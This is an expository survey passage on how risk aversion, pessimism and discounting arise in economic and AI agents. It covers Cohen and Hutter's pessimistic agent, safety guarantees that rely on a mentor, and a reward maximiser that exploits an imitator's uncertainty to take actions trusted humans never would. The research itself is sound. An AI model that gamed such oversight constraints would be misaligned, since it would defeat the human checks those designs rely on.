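A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 27% of the days for which she gives a 27% chance of rain. The opponent's probabilities would be badly calibrated. In a thousand flips of a fair coin, heads comes up about 500 times, but the shifted odds for a $100 bet on heads imply about 269. The opponent's probabilities also change with the bet. If the agent bets on tails, the opponent gives tails a 27% chance, so the probabilities the agent uses for the two sides of one coin add up to 54%. With a fixed set of models, the odds no longer worsen as the stakes rise, but they still depend on which side the agent bets on.

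They also don't respond properly to evidence. An agent that was cautious because it doubted the coin was fair should take more risk as it sees the coin land heads half the time. A CARA agent's α and the 27% both stay the same after ten thousand flips.

Hansen and Sargent tie the amount of caution to the evidence by using detection error probabilities, which measure how often a statistician with the available data would pick the wrong one of two models. A statistician trying to tell a fair coin from a 27% coin would be wrong about 22% of the time after ten flips and about 1% of the time after a hundred. So it is reasonable to guard against a 27% coin after ten flips, but hardly after a hundred. An agent that followed this advice would raise its θ as the flips accumulated and end up close to risk-neutral. At any one moment it would choose as some CARA agent does, but its caution, unlike the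 CARA agent's, would be a response to ignorance.

A bet with known odds is another way to tell them apart. An agent that only distrusts its own models should pay $50 for a flip of a coin it knows to be fair, while the CARA agent still pays $38. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) derives these preferences from axioms and links their parameters to observable choices, so economists can measure θ instead of assuming it.

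*Robust optimal investment and consumption strategies with portfolio constraints and stochastic environment* (2024) points out that a decision maker who uses relative entropy considers only alternatives that agree with the reference model about what is impossible. If the agent's model gives no chance to the payer running off with the money, no opponent can make the agent worry about it, however small the penalty for departing from the model.

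### When there is no right probability

The complaint about calibration assumes there is a correct probability to compare with, as there is for a coin. Many important decisions may not have one, a situation usually called deep uncertainty. A definition quoted in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) covers cases where analysts don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its parameters, or how to value the outcomes. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* gives climate science as an example. We have no record of many similar planets warming by three degrees, so nobody can show that a pessimistic estimate of the damage comes true too rarely.

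This is a good defence of having a set of probabilities, because an agent that settles on 7% when the evidence fits any figure between 2% and 20% claims to know more than it does. It is a weaker defence of planning for the worst member of the set. Another agent could accept the same range and plan for the middle of it, or even for the best case, without disagreeing about any fact. Deep uncertainty therefore lets us put the set in the world model, but the decision to plan for its worst end still seems to come from the agent's attitude.

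### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses this combination in a design for a cautious AI. The agent is an idealised reinforcement learner, a program that learns from experience how to collect numerical rewards. It starts with a prior over a countable collection of world models and updates it by Bayes' rule. Before acting, it selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold, β. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

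Suppose its three models have probabilities of 60%, 37% and 3%, and β is 95%. The agent keeps the first two. Plan A would earn 0.9 in the first model and 0.2 in the second, while plan B would earn 0.6 and 0.5. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an ordinary Bayesian would choose A whatever the third model predicts. The pessimistic agent compares the plans' lowest rewards in the two models it kept, 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, and chooses B.

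Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor, who may be a human or a program known to be safe. At each step the agent draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and estimates how well that mentor would do in that world. The agent lets the mentor choose the next action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

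Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They also prove a safety theorem, which is that for any event that has never happened and is simple enough to compute, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to know what the event is or describe it to the agent.

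The proof relies on a doomsday model, which is identical to the true world until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. Until E happens, this model predicts the data exactly as well as the true one, so evidence can't lower its probability relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the doomsday model on its list, and in that model causing E is worth nothing. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor.

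The probability that the agent breaks the guarantee is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world model and c is the doomsday copy's prior as a fraction of w. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.999999. The guarantee also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and that the mentor doesn't cause E. And the agent avoids all unprecedented events of this kind, including good ones.

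The pessimistic agent's caution is closer to a belief than the CARA agent's is. Cohen and Hutter show that, as data accumulate, every model on its list comes to predict the results of the agent's usual behaviour correctly. The pessimism therefore fades for familiar actions but remains for novel ones, where there isn't yet enough data to rule out the pessimistic predictions. But β isn't an estimate of anything. Two agents with identical probabilities and different values of β would behave differently, and no observation could show that either was wrong.

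Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is only computable in practice for very simple collections of models. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent's performance guarantee has no rate of convergence and that its safety bound is looser than it needs to be. They propose a different agent that gets its caution from averaging alone. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but this agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and, as far as it knows, a lot to lose. If L is 1,999, a one in a thousand chance of receiving −L forever is enough to lower the value of its best plan to −1, at which point it hands control to a mentor.

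This agent maximises an ordinary expected value, so its caution comes from its probabilities and the range of rewards it thinks possible. But its designers made it cautious by giving it a prior under which a reward of −L is a real possibility, though they know that reward will never arrive. Ebtekar and Cohen also note that the agent gives up some harmless or beneficial actions, and it is still not computable.

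Pessimism matters here because ignorance alone can make an agent less cautious. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI that maximises reward but has to stay close to a model trained to imitate trusted humans. In a novel situation, an open-minded imitator can't rule out some actions that the humans would in fact never take, so the reward maximiser can take one of them and still stay close to the imitator. An equally ignorant pessimist would hold back.

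The agent's safety also depends heavily on the mentor. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that an agent that rarely asks for help is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have prevented it. They get a positive result, without Bayesian inference, by assuming that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is about as safe in similar ones, and that the mentor's policy is of a kind that an agent can learn. If those assumptions are false, the agent can't make up for it by being more cautious.

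### Caution caused by the threat of ruin

An agent may accept the stated odds completely and still refuse a gamble because of what it expects to happen after a loss. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent that wants only to maximise its total reward over T rounds, and is neutral about risk in that total. Rewards add to its budget and losses reduce it. If the budget reaches zero, the process stops. With a budget of b, the agent's value for the remaining rounds is

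V_t(b) = max over actions a of E[ max(R_a, −b) + V_{t+1}(b′) ]

where R_a is the reward from action a, b′ is the budget afterwards, and V is zero once the budget is gone. The first term limits the agent's losses to what it has, which encourages gambling. The second term encourages caution, because a ruined agent loses all its future rewards.

In their main example, an AI assistant answers questions for a human with limited patience. The outcome is worth 10 if the human is satisfied, 1 if neutral, −20 if dissatisfied and −100 if very dissatisfied. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always leaves the human neutral. It can give a moderate answer, which satisfies the human with probability 0.9 and dissatisfies them with probability 0.1, for an average of 7. Or it can give an extreme answer, which satisfies the human with probability 0.95 but otherwise leaves them very dissatisfied,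 for an average of 4.5.

With a large budget, the assistant gives the moderate answer, as a risk-neutral agent without a budget would. Suppose instead that it has a budget of 10, with many rounds left, and needs more than 20 to survive a dissatisfied reply. It could ask for more detail eleven times, which is safe but earns only 11, or give two extreme answers, which earn 20 but end the conversation about 10% of the time. If every later round is worth roughly 7, the two plans are about equal with 100 rounds to go, at around 635 each. With 200 rounds to go, the safe plan is worth about 1,334 and the risky one about 1,267. Jarne Ornia and colleagues likewise find that the assistant stops taking the risky action between 100 and 200 rounds.

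Their theorems generalise this. An action that improves the agent's chance of survival is best when the improvement is large enough compared with the reward the agent gives up, and the improvement required tends to shrink as the horizon grows. An agent with almost all of its reward still to earn should therefore give up a lot of reward for a little more safety.

The effect reverses near the end. With a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant can lose only 10, so the extreme answer is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10, or 9. The moderate answer is worth 8, so the assistant chooses the extreme one, even though a very dissatisfied human loses far more than 10. Raising the penalty for that outcome from 100 to 10,000 wouldn't change its choice, because it would still expect to lose at most 10.

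This is the clearest case of caution that comes from the world model. The assistant values every unit of reward equally, though someone who saw only its choices might conclude that it had a curved utility function. If it learned that a sponsor would refill its budget whenever it ran out, it would go back to maximising its average reward, whereas a CARA agent would stay as cautious as before.

The explanation applies only where a loss could end or cripple the agent's activity. It can't explain why a person with a secure income turns down a coin flip to lose $100 or win $110. The model is also very simple, with a single budget, known probabilities and perfect planning.

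Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried a similar game on five language models from 2024 and 2025, as an illustration rather than a statistical test. Each model had $1 and could choose between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a golden coin that wins or loses $10 with equal chances. With three rounds to play, choosing gold first gives an average final wealth of about $6.88 and choosing silver first about $6.50, because a loss costs only the initial dollar. Three reasoning models chose gold when they had plenty of time to think. Two models without extended reasoning chose silver, and so did the reasoning models when the prompt told them to think as little as possible. Their caution in this short game came from failing to work out the consequences. With ten rounds to play, all five models chose silver, which the threat of ruin justifies.

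## Discounting and caution as by-products of limited foresight

The language models were cautious in the short coin game because they failed to work out the game. Much discounting and risk aversion may have the same cause. An agent could care equally about every date, value every dollar equally and estimate the hazard correctly, and still favour near or simple options because it can't foresee the results of the others clearly.

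### A chess program that looks a few moves ahead

A chess program aims to win, and a win on move 60 counts as much as a win on move 20. It can't follow every line of play to the end, so it searches some moves ahead, drops the branches that look bad, and scores the positions where it stops, often largely by counting pieces. Suppose it can give up a knight, worth three pawns, to win a queen, worth nine, five moves later. A program that searches three moves ahead scores the sacrifice at −3 and rejects it, while one that searches six moves ahead scores it at +6 and plays it. The two programs have the same aim, but the shorter search makes the first seem to prefer short-term gains. A faster processor would remove the difference.

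A short search causes this bias only when the program's scores leave out what lies beyond the search, as quickly computed scores do. If the program's score for the position after the sacrifice were a good estimate of its chance of winning from there, it would play the sacrifice at any search depth. Programmers also often score a quick checkmate slightly above a slow one, so that the program doesn't put off winning forever. This gives the program a real preference about time, which a faster processor would not remove.

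### A patient agent with noisy forecasts

The economists Gabaix and Laibson (2022) turn this idea into a model of discounting in *Myopia and Discounting*. Their agent has no time preference, but it has to estimate the utility of each future event by imagining it. Its estimate s of an event t periods away equals the event's true utility u plus mean-zero noise. The variance of the noise grows with t because distant events are harder to imagine.

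The agent also knows what events of this kind are usually like. Before imagining a particular trip to Philadelphia, for instance, it knows that such trips have an average utility of μ and vary around it with variance σ_u². Bayes' rule tells it to combine the impression with this prior, and to rely on the impression less the noisier it is:

estimate = μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + σ_t²/σ_u²)

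Here σ_t² is the variance of the noise at delay t. If it grows in proportion to the delay, so that σ_t² = σ²t, then

D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), with α = σ²/σ_u²

(This α is again a new quantity.) When μ is zero, the agent's average estimate of an event is D(t) times its true utility, as if the agent were a hyperbolic discounter. With α = 0.1, the agent estimates an event with a true utility of 3 at 1.5 on average when it is ten periods away, and at 0.3 when it is ninety periods away.

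The weight D(t) comes from the agent's uncertainty about how good the event will be. It is neither a value nor a hazard rate, since the agent cares about the event in full and is sure that it will happen. Gabaix and Laibson point out that an expert and a novice who face the same prospect should discount it differently, because the noise comes from the forecaster.

The agent also reverses its choices. With α at 0.2 per day, its average estimates of rewards worth 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 31 match the earlier hyperbolic discounter's valuations. A majority of such agents therefore choose the later reward on day 0. By day 30 most would choose the earlier one, because they now see its value exactly but still underestimate the later one on average. An observer who knows the true utilities can predict this reversal, but the agent can't, because a Bayesian's present estimate equals the average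 of the estimates it expects to have later. The agent therefore sees no reason to commit itself in advance.

Diebold (2017) remarked that everything in this setting, including the shape of the discount curve, depends on how the variance of forecast errors behaves. If every future date were equally hard to imagine, the agent would mark down all of them by the same fraction. Exponential discounting at 0.95 per step would require the noise variance to be about 0.67 times the prior variance after ten steps and 168 times after a hundred. Gabaix and Laibson consider it "heroic" to assume such growth. The much weaker assumption that the variance doesn't grow at an increasing pace is enough to make the discount rate fall with delay.

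The assumption that μ is near zero matters more, because the agent shrinks its estimates towards μ rather than zero. If μ is 1 and α is 0.1, the agent estimates the value of an event worth 3 as 2 from ten periods away. It estimates the value of an event worth 0.5 as 0.75 from the same distance, and this estimate rises as the event gets further away, which Gabaix and Laibson call anti-discounting. They argue that μ will often be close to zero, since good and bad events are both common and even a pleasant event takes time that could go to something else. That seems reasonable for life as a whole, but less so for holidays or dental appointments, where people know roughly what to expect.

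A version of the model in which the agent has limited computation is closer to the chess program. Suppose a future event has 20 features that affect its utility, and imagining one feature t periods ahead takes t mental steps. With 100 steps, the agent can imagine all 20 features of an event five periods away, ten features at ten periods, and two at fifty. On average, it therefore registers all of the event's departure from μ at five periods, half at ten, and a tenth at fifty, so its weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.1.

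Some of the evidence Gabaix and Laibson collect is hard to explain by impatience or mortality. In one experiment, monkeys that faced an abstract choice on a screen discounted rewards by about 10% per second, which would remove some 65% of a reward's weight in ten seconds. The same monkeys hardly discounted at all in a foraging task with the same timing. In another experiment, people who had an hour to consider how to divide work between now and later chose more patiently than people who decided at once. People with higher IQ scores discount less, which also fits the model but is weaker evidence, because they may differ in trust or tastes too.

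### Delayed payments without the delay

If mistakes in valuation cause hyperbolic discounting, people should make similar mistakes when nothing is delayed. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested this in *Complexity and Time* with 500 people recruited online. In the ordinary task, participants chose between a sum such as $42 in twelve months and various smaller sums now. In the version without delay, they chose between smaller sums and "$42 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking removed 4% of what remained. The experimenters paid everything in this version immediately, so the correct value was 42 × 0.96^12, or about $25.73, whatever the participant's tastes.

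Everyone did 18 tasks of each kind, in random order, and Enke and colleagues compared the two kinds using only the one each person did first. Participants undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times, just as they were very impatient over short delays and much less so over long ones. With real delays, the annual discount rate implied by their choices fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the copies it fell by 4.8 points, or 86% as much. A person's valuation of a delayed payment also correlated with their valuation of its copy, at 0.34 after allowing for the type of question. Fitting a standard model of present bias to the copies, which involved no delays, would imply that people give everything in the future 15% less weight than the present.

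Two further tests did not use copies. In the first, Enke and colleagues asked 645 people about hypothetical money and another 500 about food-delivery vouchers, which some of them actually received. They recorded how sure people were of their valuations and whether they answered repeated questions consistently. The discount rate fell only a tenth as steeply with delay in choices that showed no doubt or inconsistency as in the rest. In the second, 302 people saw either the payments or the dates written as sums, such as "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12" for $40. They had 25 seconds to answer, and their choices became more hyperbolic.

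This is strong evidence that errors produce much of the shape of people's discounting, but it is weak evidence about the level. The experimenters set the 4% rate in the copies, and the participants who were sure of their answers still discounted real delays, though at a more nearly constant rate. Errors also don't explain everything about the shape. When the experimenters postponed both payments by several months, the annual discount rate fell by about 4 points with real delays but rose by about 4 points in the copies, so a small preference for the present seems to be real. The choices about delayed money were hypothetical, but the voucher experiment gave similar results with real rewards.

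The copies also pose a problem for Gabaix and Laibson's model, in which noise comes from looking into the future. Enke and colleagues note that such models can't explain mistakes about immediate payments without some reinterpretation. They propose instead that people find it hard to combine an amount with a number of steps, whatever the steps are. This explanation broadens the by-product view, but it shifts the cause from poor foresight to poor calculation.

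### Lotteries without the risk

The same shrinkage can produce caution. Suppose an agent can easily value a sure $50 but has trouble valuing a gamble that is really worth $55 to it. If the noise in its impression of the gamble has a quarter of the variance of a prior centred on zero, the agent will value the gamble at 55/1.25, or $44 on average, and take the sure $50.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, removed the risk from lotteries, just as Enke and colleagues removed the delay. Participants saw a set of 100 boxes. In one example, 90 held $25 and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, the experimenter opened one box at random and paid its contents. In the riskless copy, the experimenter opened every box and paid the average, which in this example is a certain $22.50. Each participant valued 12 lotteries and 12 copies. The main run had 184 people, and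 further runs brought the total to 673.

People usually value a 90% chance of a prize below its average payoff and a 10% chance above it, and they do the reverse with losses. Oprea found this pattern about as strongly in the copies, and people who showed it more in the copies also showed it more in the lotteries. Loss aversion appeared as well. A set with 50 boxes at +$12 and 50 at −$10 pays a certain $1, the average of its boxes, but participants acted as though the negative boxes counted for more. Miscalculation could therefore partly explain why people refuse the small bets in Rabin's theorem.

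Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed the results to a confusing design. They found that the match between lotteries and copies came from the 75% of participants who had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. These participants also violated dominance 5 to 10 times as often as those in earlier studies, for example by valuing one set of boxes above another that was plainly better. Oprea replied that the critics had overestimated the confusion and had relied on the median, which describes these data poorly. Oprea also argued that the full distribution of answers in the critics' own subsample still leans significantly towards the usual errors. In a shorter reply to the blog Data Colada, Oprea added that the original paper does not reject prospect theory, the leading account of these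 patterns, as a description of what people do.

The dispute is about what kind of mistake people made. If they thought the experimenter would open one box when she would in fact open all of them, they were valuing a lottery, and the match is no evidence about its cause. If they understood the rule but couldn't work out the average, the match supports Oprea. The second reading has support from a run with 113 university students, who received more training and higher pay, and from another with easier arithmetic, since the pattern held up in both. But participants can misread a rule even after training. The experiments on delay are more convincing than the ones with boxes, because the tests with doubt and with complicated dates don't depend on anyone understanding a copy.

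### Planning less far ahead on purpose

Machine-learning researchers sometimes limit an agent's foresight deliberately. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues distinguished the discount factor that defines what the designers want from the one the agent uses to plan. When the agent has learned its model of the world from limited data, it can do better by the designers' standard if it plans with a lower discount factor than theirs.

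For example, an agent can take a nearby reward of 5, which it predicts exactly, or follow one of a hundred long plans. Each long plan is really worth 3, but the agent's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking plan will then seem to be worth about 8, so the agent picks it and gets 3. If the agent halves its estimates of all the long plans, the best one looks like 4, and the agent takes the 5. But it would also pass up a plan that was really worth 9.

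Jiang and colleagues proved a bound on the agent's loss with the same two parts. The first grows as the planning discount factor falls below the true one, because the agent ignores rewards that matter. The second grows as the planning factor rises, because with a longer horizon more policies can be optimal under some mistaken model, which gives the agent more ways to choose wrongly. More data shrinks only the second part, so the best planning factor rises towards the true one as the model improves.

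In 2020, Amit, Meir and Ciosek showed that, for several learning algorithms, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a penalty term to the quantity the algorithm minimises. They also showed that how much this helps depends on the amount and spread of the data. In 2022, Hu, Yang and colleagues showed that, for agents that learn from a fixed set of data, a lower factor can also act as a form of pessimism, like planning for the worst of several possible models. Someone watching such an agent could attribute its choices to impatience or pessimism, even though its designers wanted neither for its own sake.

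### What better foresight would change

If discounting comes from noise in an agent's forecasts, the agent should become more patient as its forecasts improve, while its values stay the same. Gabaix and Laibson use this prediction to distinguish their account from rival explanations. Experience shouldn't change a pure time preference, and it can raise or lower an agent's estimate of risk, since a merchant may learn that a customer is reliable or unreliable. But it should reduce noise, and therefore discounting. Gabaix and Laibson cite a programme that taught older workers what they would gain by claiming their pensions later. A year afterwards, four percentage points more of them were working.

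However, better foresight does not always make an agent more patient. In the experiments by Enke and colleagues, people who doubted their own answers were less patient than confident people over short delays but more patient over long ones, so removing their errors would make them discount a seven-year delay more. Likewise, someone who stopped making the errors that Oprea describes would pay more for a 90% chance of a prize and less for a 10% chance, which means they would be bolder in the first case and more cautious in the second. And an agent with a genuine time preference, or with CARA utility, would keep it however well it could forecast. It is safer to predict that better models bring an agent's choices closer to the values it already had.

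An agent that learned to favour quick rewards because its forecasts were poor might go on favouring them after its forecasts improve. For example, designers may train a reinforcement learner with a low discount factor only to keep learning stable, but the training leaves it with habits that suit that factor, and giving it a better model later may not undo them. If they persist, the agent's impatience no longer responds to evidence, which was one of the marks of a value.

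Persistence alone can't settle this, though, because people misvalued the shrunken payments even when it cost them money, and nobody prefers to get 0.96^12 wrong. The deciding evidence is what the agent does once it sees the right answer. Enke and Graeber found in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely as others to follow expert advice to be more patient. Those people seem to have treated their impatience as an error. The chess program would treat its refusal to sacrifice the knight the same way, since it still has winning as a separate standard to judge by. The objection succeeds against an agent with no such standard. If training has built the shortcut into the scores by which the agent ranks outcomes, the agent can foresee the distant reward perfectly and still pass it up, and nothing in the agent marks the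 choice as a mistake.

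## Whether behaviour can tell beliefs from values

An agent that values a coin flip for $100 at only $38 may have a curved utility function, think its chance of winning is below half, or be miscalculating the flip's value. Some decision theorists doubt that observing more of its choices can show which explanation is right, even for someone who knows every choice the agent would ever make, because choices depend only on probabilities multiplied by utilities.

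### The same choices from different beliefs

Suppose a farmer thinks a wet summer and a dry one are equally likely, and a dollar is worth the same to her after either. Her neighbour thinks a wet summer is twice as likely as a dry one. But a wet summer would bring him a good harvest, so each dollar would then be worth half as much to him. Take any plan that pays x if the summer is wet and y if it is dry. Its expected utility is

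- for the farmer, 1/2 × u(x) + 1/2 × u(y)
- for the neighbour, 2/3 × 1/2 × u(x) + 1/3 × u(y), which is 1/3 × u(x) + 1/3 × u(y)

The neighbour's figure is always two thirds of the farmer's, so they rank all such plans the same way. No bet or insurance contract could reveal that they disagree about the weather.

The trick works for any number of states. We can replace the probability p(s) of each state with some other probability q(s), as long as no state gets zero, and multiply the utilities in that state by p(s)/q(s). Baccelli notes in *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021) that we could therefore describe all expected utility maximisers as having the same beliefs, and attribute every difference between them to their values.

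Choices can't even show which states an agent thinks possible, because an agent may ignore payoffs in a state either because it gives that state zero probability or because it doesn't care what it gets there. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines an expert who expects a certain candidate to win an election but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. She won't bet any money on him, so anyone who relies on her bets will conclude that he has no chance.

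Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences between acts, but the probabilities are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. Robert Aumann questioned this assumption in a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971 and published in 1987, using the case of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Savage replied that the problem was serious but he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas 2025, *Belief identification by proxy*).

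Baccelli supposes that the husband thinks his wife is as likely to die as to live. To him, x dollars are worth x if she lives and √x if she dies, because her death would make him more cautious. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × 10 = 5). For a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death (0.5 × 3 = 1.5, against 0.9). The two choices conflict on which event is more likely, so an observer can at least tell that his bets are not a reliable guide to his beliefs. If each dollar were instead worth half as much to him after her death, his bets would be consistent, but they would imply that her chance of dying was one in three.

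In 1990 the statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that an agent's apparent beliefs can depend on the currency of the bets. Suppose a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 200 yen in another, and an agent is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first state and winning a dollar in the second. An observer who assumes that a dollar always has the same utility concludes that the agent thinks the states equally likely. An observer who pays in yen finds that the agent values 100 yen in the first state as much as 200 yen in the second. If he assumes that a yen always has the same utility, he concludes that the agent assigns the states probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

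This kind of redescription changes an agent's attitudes to risk less than its beliefs. The Arrow–Pratt measure, −u″/u′, stays the same when we multiply all the utilities in a state by a constant. Baccelli therefore argues that in Savage's framework we can largely infer what an agent wants from its choices, even though we can't infer what it believes. But this assumes that the agent uses the same probabilities for every act. If both the probabilities and the utilities can vary with the act, changes in one can again offset changes in the other. For example, the agent that imagines an opponent shifting the odds makes the same choices as a CARA agent, but its utility function is linear.

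### Probabilities as degrees of caring

Beliefs and values mix further in the theory of Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and desirabilities to the same propositions, including propositions about its own acts. *Probability is real and value is complex*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the theory with a diagram that plots each event as an arrow, with its probability, P, on one axis and its probability times its desirability, Q, on the other. Rotating all the arrows together changes the probabilities and desirabilities but not the agent's preferences.

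A reader's comment on the post applies this to risk aversion. Let M be the payoff of a gamble in hundreds of dollars, and take a risk-neutral agent with accurate beliefs. Its choices stay the same if we give it the utility function M/(1 + M), which has diminishing marginal utility, and also multiply the probability of each result by 1 + M, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. For a fair coin flip for $100 or nothing, the new probabilities are 2/3 for winning and 1/3 for losing. The utility of $100 is now 1/2, so the flip is worth 1/3. A sure $50 is worth 0.5/1.5, which is also 1/3. The agent is still indifferent between them, but we now describe it as risk-averse and too optimistic about winning.

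The drawback of the new description is that the cautious optimist must think that whichever side it bets on becomes more likely. In a similar example from the post, a traveller has to treat her choice of path as evidence about which of two worlds she is in, although the choice and the world don't affect each other. Savage's axioms exclude such beliefs, which the post describes as "cheating". Jeffrey's theory also limits redescription. The factor that multiplies the probabilities must be positive for every possibility, and if an agent's desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower bound, the factor must be constant, so the agent has only one set of probabilities.

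Some people on LessWrong conclude that probabilities may be a kind of value. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai considers the idea that all possible worlds are real and that a probability measures how much one cares about a world. He leans towards it because the probabilities someone assigns before seeing any evidence seem arbitrary, and people are allowed to have arbitrary values. One reader objected that he might then as well care only about worlds where everything goes his way. Dai answered that people don't have such values, and asked whether the reader would really start putting his money into lottery tickets if he were convinced that all possible worlds were real.

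Evidence changes beliefs and not values, so learning can separate a belief from a fixed attitude to outcomes, but it can't separate a prior belief from a fixed degree of caring about whole worlds. Suppose a coin either is fair or has a 26% chance of heads. One risk-neutral agent thinks the two possibilities equally likely, so it expects heads with a probability of 38% and values a bet that pays $100 on heads at $38. Another is 80% sure that the coin is fair, but cares four times as much about money in the world where it is loaded. Its weights on the two worlds, 0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 4, are equal, so it also values the bet at $38. After a hundred flips with fifty heads, both agents will pay very nearly $50 for the bet. The evidence favours the fair coin by a factor of almost half a million, and it shifts the ratio between the two weights by that factor whether or not caring was part of them.

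### The case for a real distinction

The sceptical argument shows that choices of one kind don't determine an agent's beliefs, but the agent may still have beliefs. Joyce (1999) calls it wrong-headed to try to reduce the laws of rational belief to other laws of practical reason. The physicist E. T. Jaynes derived the rules of probability from requirements on consistent reasoning before introducing utilities.

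Beliefs also affect behaviour outside the choice an observer is watching. The farmer and her neighbour would make the same bets, but they would give different answers to a visitor planning a picnic. If the neighbour's harvest were insured, a dollar would be worth the same to him in both states and he would bet more heavily on rain, while the farmer would not. Tsakas therefore thinks that assuming state-independent utility is harmless for predicting more choices of the same kind, but not for predicting what people will do in a new context. If an agent stores its forecasts separately and combines them with whatever goal it currently has, an observer's claims about its beliefs can be right or wrong.

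A determined sceptic can treat all this as further betting. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi suggests that anticipating an event means betting time on thinking about its consequences. But he finds that bets don't define probabilities cleanly either. Someone who expects hyperinflation may still decline a bet that pays ten dollars if it happens, because ten dollars would then be worth little. His best substitute for money is a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth affects its value. This works for ordinary questions, but only because we already know something about what the person values. Matolcsi would not use it for questions such as whether we live in a simulation, because it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside or outside the simulation.

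### Changing the stakes and the side of the bet

If we assume a little about an agent, we can learn a lot from a few well-chosen bets. The table compares four agents that all put a value of $38 on a coin flip that pays $100 on heads. The loaded-coin agent gives its doubt about the coin as much weight as it would give ten earlier flips.

| Agent | $100 on heads | $10 on heads | $100 on tails | $100 on heads, after 50 heads in 100 flips |
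|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARA with α = 0.01, thinks the coin is fair | $38 | $4.88 | $38 | $38 |
| Risk-neutral, thinks heads has a 38% chance | $38 | $3.80 | $62 | $49 |
| Risk-neutral, thinks the coin is fair, but money is worth only 0.61 times as much to it after heads | $38 | $3.80 | $62 | $38 |
| Imagines an opponent who shifts the odds, with θ = $100 | $38 | $4.88 | $38 | $38 |

A choice between a sure $4.50 and the $10 flip separates the CARA agent, which takes the flip, from the loaded-coin agent, which takes the $4.50. Switching the prize to tails also separates them. Neither change distinguishes the loaded-coin agent from the agent that has less use for money after heads, but the hundred flips help to do so. Nothing in the table separates the CARA agent from the agent with the imaginary opponent, although they might behave differently if the opponent became weaker as evidence accumulated,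 as Hansen and Sargent recommend.

The test assumes that each agent has a simple form. A risk-neutral agent that suspected the experimenter of cheating only when the stakes were high would value the $10 flip at close to $5 and the $100 flip at $38, like the CARA agent. A large number of bets can rule out many such explanations, but someone can always invent another.

An observer can also measure the curve of an agent's utility function without knowing the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent is indifferent between getting $100 if it rains and $10 if it doesn't, and getting m dollars if it rains and b dollars if it doesn't, where b is more than 10. Suppose it is also indifferent between getting m if it rains and $10 if it doesn't, and getting nothing if it rains and b if it doesn't. The agent loses as much utility going from $100 to m as from m to nothing, because the same gain in dry weather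 makes up for each loss. So m is halfway between $100 and nothing in utility, whatever the agent thinks about rain. For a risk-neutral agent, m is $50, and for the CARA agent it is $38. *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency* checks whether midpoints found with bets on one event are also midpoints with bets on another. The cautious husband would fail this check. The agent with the imaginary opponent would pass with the same midpoints as the CARA agent, so the method measures the curve without showing what causes it.

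### What the theorems allow

An observer who watches an agent in one unchanging environment may learn nothing about its patience. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.95 is three steps from a reward of 10, and at each step it can stop and take 8 instead. Continuing is worth 8.57 to it at the first step, 9.03 at the second and 9.5 at the third, so it never stops. An agent with γ = 0, which cares only about immediate reward, would behave identically if it enjoyed the three steps themselves at 8.57, 9.03 and 9.5. Every patient agent has a short-sighted counterpart that behaves the same way, because its immediate reward for each action equals the patient agent's total discounted value for that action.

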